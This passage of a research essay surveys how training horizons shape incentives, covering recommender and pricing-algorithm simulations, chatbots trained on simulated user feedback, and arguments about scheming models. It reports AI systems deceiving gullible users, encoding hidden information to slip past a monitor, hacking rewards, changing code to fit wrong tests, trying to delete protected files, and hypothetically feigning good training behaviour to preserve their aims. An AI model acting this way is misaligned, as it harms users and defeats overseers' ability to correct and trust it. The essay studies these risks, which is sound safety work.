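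With copying, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left.

An accurate recommender might change its users more simply because it is accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those with copying caused more change than those without when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. That is plausible, but accuracy is partly a result of the change, because a single type of user is easier to predict than ten. Two recommenders with the same accuracy may therefore differ in skill. The pattern also appeared only when user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

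Here, context swapping slowed learning in the plain recommenders and made no clear difference to how much the copying changed users. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the 20 worlds become more different over time, so behaviour that works in one may be wrong for the next. Real groups of users differ from the start, so swapping looks unpromising for deployed recommenders.

### The limits of a built-in incentive

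The experimenters built the incentive into all of these worlds, so we can't infer from the results how common or strong such incentives are in real products. The results do show that the objective alone doesn't determine which incentives a learner acts on. Adding an outer loop changed the behaviour while the loss, the rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, so an engineer who checked only the stated horizon would have missed the change.

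Failures in these tests may not carry over to a chatbot. In both unit tests, the benefit arrives one step after the action and is large compared with the immediate loss. The chatbot's offer to continue takes three months to bring people back, and many other things affect whether they return, so an outer loop would need far more data to detect the benefit.

Passing results in the unit tests may not carry over to language models either. The learners in these tests are too simple to represent the future, but a language model can reason about what will happen after the current conversation. An incentive that has no effect under plain gradient descent in a two-number prediction problem could still affect a model that works out the consequences for itself.

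### Pricing algorithms with a long stated horizon

Economists have simulated a related problem on a much larger scale. Two competing sellers would both earn more if both charged high prices, but each can earn more right away by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used two Q-learning algorithms as the sellers. Each chose among 15 prices based on both sellers' last prices, and picked at random less often over time. The algorithms didn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to keep prices high.

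The algorithms learned to charge high prices anyway. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a monopolist would earn, their average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In a typical setting, learning took about 850,000 rounds of pricing.

The discount factor was 0.95, which by the usual rule of thumb means a horizon of about 20 periods. The learners were not told to set high prices, but their objective counted later profit, so a strategy that gives up an immediate gain to protect future profit would fall within the objective's stated horizon.

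Calvano and colleagues believe the algorithms learned such a strategy. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old level. They interpret the response as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. In line with this, the profit gain fell to 16% when they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, and a gain of about 12% could come just from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. Algorithms without memory, which can't punish, also priced almost competitively.

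### Pricing algorithms that ignore the future

In other simulations, prices rise even though the algorithms give later profit no weight. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) simulated two sellers of identical goods that cost 2 to make. Buyers chose the cheaper seller and would pay up to 10. The algorithms had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't reward or punish each other. Yet in 100 runs the median price settled at 8.34 and the lowest at 5.06, compared with a competitive price of about 2.1.

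At a shared price of 8.34, each seller earned 3.17. Either could have taken the whole market and earned over 6.2 immediately by charging slightly less. The algorithms therefore gave up almost half the profit available on the current step, even though their objective included no later reward to make up for it.

They missed it because each algorithm updated only its estimate for the price it had just charged. All the estimates started unrealistically high and fell as the algorithm tried the prices. If an algorithm tried a good price while its rival happened to be cheaper, it earned nothing and lowered its estimate for that price. Once both happened to charge the same high price, and it earned more than they estimated for any other price, they kept charging it.

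When Asker and colleagues let the algorithms calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's current price, all 100 runs settled at 2.13, after about 105 rounds. A rougher version of this calculation, which used only the fact that higher prices sell less, limited the highest final price to 3.84. Better information about immediate profit removed most or all of the effect on prices, so the high prices were a mistake in short-term optimization.

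*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how such mistakes can last. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each have $2 to keep or put into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally between them. With g at 1.8, each player gets $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. Keeping the money earns a player $0.20 more than contributing, whatever the other does.

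Two Q-learning algorithms without memory nevertheless contributed most of the time, in irregular cycles. While both contribute, occasional experiments raise the estimated value of keeping the money. One algorithm switches to keeping, and the other soon follows because contributing alone pays badly. Both now keep the money and earn only 2, so their estimates for keeping fall quickly. Their estimates for contributing hardly change because they seldom try it, so those estimates still reflect the period when both contributed. Before long they return to contributing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It resembles Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning result, with a second player in place of the agent's past self.

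If both players start with the same estimates, the cooperative cycle can persist only when the rate of random exploration is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g at 1.8, that is about 67%, far above the 10% or less that researchers normally use. The discount factor was 0.9 in these runs, but it doesn't appear in the formula, so the cycle doesn't depend on valuing the future. Banchio and Mantegazza also find the effect in a pricing example with a discount factor of 0. They prove that the effect disappears in games like these if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate, which agrees with Asker and colleagues' findings.

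Calvano and colleagues' memoryless algorithms priced almost competitively, while those of Asker and colleagues did not. *Algorithmic Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, attributes the difference to exploration. Their algorithms try prices at random, whereas Asker and colleagues' move mechanically from one overestimated price to the next. But in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) added random experiments to their myopic algorithms, which lowered prices only a little. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes other simulations, by Abada and colleagues, in which algorithms that explored enough did not collude. Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold may reconcile these results, since exploration below it would leave the cycle in place. More competition also helps, as Asker and colleagues' myopic algorithms showed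 little tendency toward high prices when there were five sellers.

### Rechecking the long-horizon result

If short-sighted algorithms can reach high prices by mistake, far-sighted ones might be doing the same. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* by repeating Calvano and colleagues' experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms. Prices were again high, on average two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The algorithms also responded to a forced price cut as they had in the original experiment, and a one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

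They then froze the algorithms and ran further tests, which fit the punishment explanation poorly:

- In 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price when the experimenters forced a price increase.
- In 914 pairs, play returned to the same pattern from every possible combination of past prices, so the recovery after a cut would have followed any disturbance.
- When an algorithm faced an opponent programmed to cooperate until undercut and then charge the competitive price forever, 77% undercut it within four periods.
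- When the experimenters paired algorithms from different training runs, the price index fell by 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134.

The most direct test was to calculate the best possible reply to each algorithm's frozen strategy. That reply would have raised the partner's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that undercutting would often have been profitable if planned well, but the algorithms had stopped experimenting before they found out how.

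Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, each algorithm was playing a best response along the path that prices took. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair in 1,024 in which both algorithms were playing best responses. As they read it, the earlier check covered only single-step deviations, while theirs allows a seller to keep deviating.

This weakens the case that the algorithms raised prices through foresight, but doesn't remove it. The strongest remaining evidence is that prices fell when the discount factor was lowered, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only a discount factor of 0.95. That evidence is imperfect too, because changing the discount factor also changes how fast the algorithm effectively learns, as Calvano and colleagues note. Repeating the new tests at several discount factors, while holding the effective speed of learning constant,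 would better separate the two explanations.

Foresight and error may both contribute to high prices. Asker and colleagues found that when algorithms value future profit and remember past prices, full information about alternative prices lowers the prices they charge substantially but can still leave them above the competitive level. However, much of the increase also appears in algorithms without memory, which can't punish rivals for past price cuts.

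The simulations also differ from real markets. The 2025 survey finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Learning could also be too slow, since a million rounds would take 114 years if prices changed once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that a newer class of algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster in some runs, but these algorithms maximize average reward over time, so their stated horizon is long.

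Simpler pricing software may be more relevant. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from data and then choose the price that looks most profitable. Even when the sellers experiment independently, their prices become correlated and can settle above the competitive level, without any seller threatening or punishing another.

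## Language-model experiments with user feedback and with shorter or longer reward horizons

A pricing algorithm works only with numbers such as past prices and profits. A language model has many more ways to raise its score because it can infer from a few sentences who is writing and what reply that person would like. In most experiments so far, language models exploited a flawed short-term score. In a few, they prepared for a later reward, but the stated horizon in those experiments already included that reward.

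### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot much as the company with the weekly updates did. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, they updated the model using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. The updated model then held the conversations for the next round.

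The experimenters chose four settings in which users might reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | Replies per conversation | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | Support for a bad habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | 2 | Replies that didn't mention a failed booking | To claim the booking had worked, or to steer users away from booking |
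| Advice on a risky action | 2 | Replies that came after they had taken the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the action |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some of the advice on risky actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are now old and small, so the cause of the misbehaviour matters more than its frequency.

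In the experiments in the table, every user rewards the harmful reply, which is implausible for the therapy-style chats. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed in users who preferred sound advice. The "gameable" users, who still rewarded the harmful reply, had profiles describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits and to behave properly with everyone else.

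Such a small share is enough because the model can encourage only the gameable users. Suppose, for illustration, that encouragement raises the rating by 3 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 3 with anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that encourages everyone loses 2.88 points on average, while a model that encourages only the gameable users gains 0.06. The gain shrinks as the group gets smaller, but it never becomes a loss as long as the model can tell the users apart.

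The model could distinguish gameable users from others even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this difference even faster. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

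One of the two main fixes Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety examples into the training data, in some runs as 75% of it. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were a poor guide in any case, since the model scored the same on them after training with 2% gameable users as it had before.

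The other fix was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned a different form of deception. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had worked, it talked users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This happened even though the experimenters had explicitly told the filter that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones was enough to make the chatbot's replies consistently harmful.

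### How far ahead the training reached

Most of this behaviour is short-term optimization of a bad score. The therapy-style and political conversations consist of a single reply, so there is no later reward to work toward. A lie about a booking earns a good rating because the user gives the rating before finding out, and the complaint they would make at the airport never enters the data. Each round also draws its simulated users independently of what earlier versions of the model said, so the experiment leaves out how the weekly chatbot might benefit in April from its replies in January.

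The advice setting comes closest to a longer reward horizon. After the model's first reply, the user decides whether to take the risky action, and the model then replies again. Training credits both replies with the conversation's average rating, so an opening reply that slightly lowered the first rating could still be reinforced if it led to a happier user afterwards. Finding out whether the model made this trade-off would require comparing the ratings of opening replies before and after training. The incentive was artificial because the simulation made the risky action turn out well.

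Williams and colleagues tested reward horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a longer horizon with a better algorithm.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also trained a model over whole conversations with a simulated user. A reward model scored each reply by estimating how much people would like it, and training used the average score. The score kept rising, but performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then fell. Training on single replies had produced the same pattern and some of the same tricks, such as packing several questions into one reply. Counting later replies mostly gave the model more chances to exploit flaws in how the reward model scored each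 one.

### Simulated audiences and real ones

Experiments with simulated users can be misleading about what would happen with real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users are less sycophantic than the models they talk to, while simulated users are more sycophantic than the models. With real users, sycophancy on one side of the conversation tended to increase it on the other. With simulated users, the model became slightly less sycophantic on its next turn when the user became more so. Training on simulated users could therefore miss an escalation that would occur with real ones.

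*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model partly to earn Love Reactions, which real users can attach to messages. Messages that had received them in the past often contained a warm goodbye. As the experimenters gave this signal more weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and some replies from the most heavily trained version repeated it over and over. The correlation in past reactions explains this better than a goal of keeping users would, since goodbyes tend to end conversations. Similarly, a correlation with correct answers explained why models copied hints in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues.

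In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In each contest, 20 simulated people chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and training made the model more likely to write the kind of message that won. On social media, one trained version of Qwen won 57.5% of its contests against the original model, and 4.8% of its posts contained disinformation, compared with 1.7% of the original's.

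That is nearly a threefold increase from a low base. Llama also became more engaging on social media, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in one version. Some of the paper's headline comparisons also mix models. The abstract, for example, pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Still, misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers.

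Each message in these contests wins or loses right away. The competition therefore shows how pressure for immediate approval can affect honesty, but it provides no evidence about whether a model will accept a loss now for a gain later.

### Feedback loops without weight updates

A model can adjust to feedback even when nobody updates its weights, because its earlier attempts and their results become part of the next prompt. In 2024, Pan and colleagues used the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where a model's later attempts serve the stated goal better than its first but are less safe. This can happen through output refinement, where the model keeps rewriting a piece of text in response to feedback, or through policy refinement, where it changes its plan of action, for example after an error message.

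Pan and colleagues found both forms, as Wan, Chen and colleagues recount in *LCO* (2026). GPT-4's tweets became more toxic as it tried to increase engagement, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. Wan and colleagues reran the tweet task and added a test in which agents use simulated tools, with risks such as privacy leaks and financial loss:

| Model | Tweet runs in which toxicity rose | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour |
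|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

If toxicity changed only at random, it would rise in about half the runs, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence by itself. The other three figures are well above half. All the models tested are older ones. GPT-3.5 also scored the engagement, so the figures don't measure how real readers would respond.

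The toxicity seems to have been a side effect. Wan and colleagues had the models list safety constraints before starting, then write several candidate tweets, combine and rewrite them, and pick the best. With this method, toxicity rose in only 37% of GPT-4's runs, and engagement improved at least as much as before. A simpler instruction to put safety first worked even better for GPT-3.5 and Qwen, but not for the other two models.

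In the tool tasks, the weaker model, GPT-3.5, behaved unsafely in 10% of tasks when the simulated tools never failed and in 32% when they could fail up to twice. The rate dropped to 8% when they could fail up to three times, perhaps because the agent gave up. GPT-4 showed no such rise.

Feedback can also mislead newer models that write code. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases that they couldn't edit. To stay correct, a model with a correct program had to leave it unchanged, even though changing it would pass more tests. Even the latest models often changed their code to fit the incorrect tests, and adding such examples to the training only partly fixed the problem.

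In both the tweet and code experiments, the model improves its next result, and there is no sign that it accepts a worse result now to get a better one later. But stored memories could lengthen the delay between an action and its effect on later behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that save their experiences and look them up when a similar task arrives. The agents learned shortcuts that had coincided with past success. When the experimenters removed the memory, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell to zero for every model.

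Removing everything the agent remembers successfully cuts the path from past results to present behaviour, but it is a broad intervention. The experimenters also wrote some of the memories themselves. In a customer service scenario, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly after particular incidents, whereas repeated training changes behaviour gradually. An agent that recorded in April which of January's customers had returned could respond to results that took three months to appear, without any retraining.

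### Foresight from an overseer

MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, changes the horizon of training directly. Write s for the current situation and a for an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards

whereas their method maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The trainers split each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary update on those steps.

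Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could reinforce what the model did in the first, so the comparison is close to an ideal version of the path-cutting test.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the model trained one step at a time but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

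The prompts told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues think the prompts subtly affected what the model explored and learned, so the result may not carry over to a model that is trying to do well.

The second task was to review loan applications. The model had to summarize an application without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

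Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the score above 0.4, with almost no penalties from the monitor. The model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. Given two applications that were identical except for nationality, it described the finances of the English applicant, who was marked for rejection in the data, more negatively than those of the Welsh one. When the experimenters swapped only the nationalities, the model's score dropped sharply. The model trained one step at a time scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

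This is good evidence that language models can learn to use one step to prepare for reward in the next. It does not show that they will give up reward in the first step to do so, because the simple tests were correct and the biased summaries avoided the penalty, so the models lost little or no reward there. In the programming task, giving up some reward on the tests could still have raised the total, since the tests' score counted only a tenth as much as the program's. The later reward also fell within the stated horizon of ordinary training, so the models did what their objective favoured over two steps. The experiment did not test whether training can reach past the horizon that engineers set.

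The gridworld with the camera does involve a sacrifice, but only of the few extra steps needed to block the camera, and it uses simple agents rather than language models. In a variant, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon had to be before it learned to cheat. This is what one would expect if later reward drives the behaviour, since a longer plan should need a longer horizon.

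Farquhar and colleagues also started one set of agents from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training one step at a time removed the habit in about as many training steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. So the method can remove a cheat that agents have already learned, as well as keep them from discovering one. However, the approval favoured the intended behaviour, so the habit might have lasted longer if the trainers had only stopped rewarding it.

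### What the short horizon costs

An agent trained this way almost always earns less of the reward it trains on. In the programming task, that loss was worth accepting because the extra reward had no real value. But if a surprising plan is good, the agent loses a real benefit. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved of it in advance.

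How much performance the agent loses depends on the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training one step at a time finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the future reward that policy would earn. If the approval equals the future reward a human expert would earn, the result is at least as good as the expert. Real overseers will be less accurate, but in the gridworld even very noisy approval allowed good performance without cheating when the horizon was a suitable length greater than one step.

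A shorter horizon isn't guaranteed to be safer, though. The same paper constructs a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent can also stumble on the first part of a cheat because that part earns immediate reward. The method also doesn't prevent cheats that take a single step, such as a program that stores the expected answer to each test. Most of the flattery and lies in the experiments of Williams and colleagues take a single step, so shortening the horizon wouldn't remove them. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

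*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up the gridworld experiment. In the original data, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with scores from a classifier trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, which is closer to what developers could build. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

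The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating isn't much reassurance. Longer runs would show whether imperfect approval prevents cheating once the agent is competent.

### Waiting for the outcome before rating

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and included later outcomes in the score. In its main task, a chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. Training on ratings given right after the conversation made shoppers more satisfied at the time but worse off. The chatbot learned, for instance, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. The paper's alternative method used a language model to simulate the purchase and show the rater whether the product met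 the shopper's needs before asking for a rating.

They then tested both versions of a Llama-3-8B chatbot on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

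Immediate satisfaction was only 0.05 lower for the chatbot trained on later ratings, a gap that could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group. As in the loan experiment, the trainers' choice of what to count changed the behaviour, and the chatbot did not need to trade present approval for future approval.

These results appear to conflict with Farquhar and colleagues' warning to keep real or simulated outcomes out of the score. The difference may be whether the model can influence the outcome it is judged on. The shopping chatbot can't change a television's resolution. In the loan task, however, a frozen model read the summary and made the decisions that set the approval score, and the model in training learned to sway the frozen model. Outcomes are therefore safer to use when they depend on facts the model can't change than when they depend on someone who has read what it wrote.

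Most conversations fall into the riskier group. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating the conversation that might follow and rating the whole exchange. This rewards a chatbot for asking a question now that leads to a better answer later, but it also rewards replies that make the user easier to please in later turns. A simulation can't be relied on to show how real users would react. The *PRISM-X* comparison suggests that simulated conversations may become less like human ones the longer they run, so lengthening the horizon this way also increases the effect of the simulator's errors on training.

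## Whether training on short episodes produces models with long-term aims

In the loan experiment, the model learned to prepare for a reward one step later because its training counted that reward. Some safety researchers worry about a model that chooses its actions to bring about a result next year, although its training counted nothing past the current conversation. Such a distant result would be a long-term aim.

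A training process can push toward long-run outcomes without giving the model a long-term aim. Population-based training made simple learners cooperate for later reward, even though they couldn't represent the future. A model could also develop a long-term aim without that pressure: the weekly chatbot might come to care whether its users return in April even if no results from April were ever used to update it.

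The difference matters most when the process stops. If the company stopped updating the chatbot and cancelled its quarterly comparisons, there would be no more selection for keeping users. A model that aimed to keep users would still try to, and might find new ways to do so.

### Aims without an end date

Carlsmith calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it extends past the incentivized episode, and suggests that goals may have no time limit unless training adds one. Suppose a model gets five minutes to solve a math problem. It could easily learn the goal of solving the problem, and that goal needn't end when the five minutes are up. "Solve the problem" is also simpler than "solve the problem, but only before 3:05", so training that favours simple goals would favour the one with no time limit.

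Models may also measure time differently from their trainers. An episode ends at a particular calendar time, but a model may keep track of tokens, simulated steps or clicks. For example, an assistant might learn to finish its tasks within 100 clicks, but those clicks could take two minutes, or a month if the assistant has to wait for people to reply. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because only a limit in calendar time would reliably keep a goal inside the episode.

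However, a model can lack long-term aims without having learned any time cut-off. If it aims only to reply honestly, the reply's later effects are irrelevant to that aim, and "be honest" is as simple as "solve the problem". Simplicity therefore favours long-term aims only if the model aims at results in the world.

Longer episodes might make long-term aims more likely. Carlsmith expects a model trained on month-long episodes to get more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, which could make it easier for the model to start caring about them. But the training updates still don't directly push the model to care about the month after. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a time horizon of "five minutes" isn't clearly simpler than one of "a month".

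### Aims taken from people

Language models first learn from text written by people, who make plans years or generations ahead. If someone asks a model how a famous founder would run a company, a faithful imitation will include the founder's ten-year ambitions. The model might also slip into a far-sighted character without being asked. Changing the prompt could show whether the aim belongs to the model or only to the role. If the ambitions disappear when the founder's name is removed, the model can plan far ahead but hasn't adopted the aim.

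A short episode's reward can also depend on a forecast of long-term results. Suppose a manager rewards a model each day for actions that look likely to raise next year's profit. Carlsmith points out that if the manager judges well and is hard to fool, a model that really aims at next year's profit might score as well as any other.

Training could just as well produce a model that aims to impress the manager. This model and one with the long-term aim would act differently only where the manager's forecast is wrong, and in those cases the model that aims to impress would score higher. Forecasting errors therefore push training toward the short-term aim.

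Even if training produces a long-term aim, the manager may not know which one. A plan might make the company successful in three years while doing great harm to outsiders. A reward given after three years could take the harm into account, but a manager who rewards the plan earlier and can't foresee the harm will give the same reward to a model that cares about it and one that doesn't.

### Doing well now to gain power later

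A long-term aim can also give a model a reason to score well in training. Suppose a model has acquired the aim of understanding as much of the universe as it can. At first it loses some reward because it sometimes neglects its tasks to follow its curiosity. Then it learns that it is in training and that updates will change it if it scores badly. This gives it a reason to do every task the way its trainers want, so that it keeps its aim until it has more freedom. Training then no longer weakens the aim, because the aim produces the behaviour that training rewards. Carlsmith uses the term "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power for itself or other AI systems.

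In this version, the aim arises for some unrelated reason, and the model then acts to protect it. In another, gradient descent creates the aim because scheming would raise the score. Carlsmith is less sure of this one, because a gradient reflects only the effects of tiny changes to the parameters. Extending a model's curiosity slightly beyond the current episode probably wouldn't make scheming worthwhile, since the model would still be in training then. That first small change would bring no extra reward, so gradient descent wouldn't favor it.

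Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend the next few days with his family. No tiny adjustment to his brain would make him devote himself to the far future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out the second version, because people have poor intuitions about what many small improvements can achieve. Some once thought, for example, eyes couldn't have evolved.

In 2023, Carlsmith gave a personal estimate of about 25% for the probability of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human-level, understands its situation and has gone through standard training. The estimate assumes training on varied, long-horizon tasks, so it doesn't cover short episodes. Carlsmith suggests that shorter tasks could reduce the risk.

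### What works against long-term aims

An update can weaken a long-term aim whenever pursuing the aim reduces reward within the episode. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a math problem would score nothing if it spent them writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century. Developers can deliberately create more of these situations. They could offer a model that collects gold coins the chance to give up coins now for more after the episode, and penalize it for accepting.

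The method works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once a model understands this, if it wants coins over all time, it may refuse the trade to avoid being changed, and the developers will learn nothing from its refusal.

How strongly ordinary training discourages a long-term aim depends on how often the aim conflicts with earning reward in the current episode. As a hypothetical example, if a model faces this conflict in one episode out of 200 and gives up half the episode's reward each time, it earns 0.25% less on average than a model without the aim. If the conflict never arises, the two models earn the same, and which one training produces depends only on chance or some other difference between them.

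A scheming model has to do extra reasoning to check whether doing well still serves its long-term aim. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals. Redwood Research adds that doing well may always serve that aim during training, in which case the check would never affect the model's behaviour and the part of the model that performs it could gradually disappear. This would leave a model that pursues good scores for their own sake.

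### Does reward become a goal?

Researchers disagree about whether training on reward makes a model aim for reward, even within the episode. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that it usually doesn't. When a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, for example, the update strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If none of those computations involved thinking about reward, the update doesn't strengthen that kind of thinking.

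Turner argues that even if the robot later discovers that a person delivers its reward by pressing a button, it still has no reason to press the button itself. It might even have a reason not to, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up. Turner also notes that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people don't generally make that their main goal.

The argument is weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning and grow stronger when they help the model earn reward. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model whose main goal is its reward signal. A model that cheats on a coding test may only have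 learned an unintended way to finish the task.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. The clearest cases are programs that search through possible futures for the one with the most reward. Gwern's argument also allows that simpler training might produce a network that has learned to search this way internally. If so, we can't tell from the training algorithm alone whether a model pursues reward.

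Turner's argument does little to rule out long-term aims in general. For example, a robot whose aim is for rooms to be tidy may well aim for them to be tidy next year too.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider what else might decide the matter if a reward-seeker, a schemer and a model with a patchwork of narrow motives all score equally well in training. The influences they list conflict:

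- Simplicity favours reward-seekers and schemers, because each has a single aim that works everywhere.
- The number of possible aims favours schemers, because a great many long-term aims would lead to the same good behaviour in training.
- Speed favours the patchwork, because narrow habits need the least reasoning, and it favours reward-seekers over schemers.

Nobody has measured how strong these influences are. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the account leaves out what a model might conclude by reflecting on its own motives. Carlsmith considers such reflection another possible source of long-term aims.

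### Reward in this episode or in all of them

A model that seeks reward might seek it only for the current episode, or for every copy of itself in every episode. A 2026 LessWrong analysis examines which is more likely. Text about AI often describes a model as one individual with one name, so a model may start out with a broad idea of what counts as its own reward. In one transcript, a model that researchers had trained to cheat deliberately wrote a weak prompt for a cheating detector, even though the detector would never have judged that episode. This is only weak evidence for the broader aim, since researchers had trained the model to cheat.

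Training can select against aims that extend beyond the current episode when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and developers then start a second episode that rewards it for an honest account of what it did. A model that wants only the current reward will confess, but one that wants reward in future episodes may give up that reward and stay silent so that the developers don't fix the loophole. Similarly, if several copies work on the same program and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that stops to help another will score lower. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, plain policy gradients removed cooperation for the same reason.

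If every episode is a coding puzzle that affects no other episode, a model that cares only about the current episode and one with a broader aim behave identically, and no update favours either. The analysis suggests that current training mostly looks like this, so a model could keep the broader aim without having to hide it. Companies may change this by training copies to work together.

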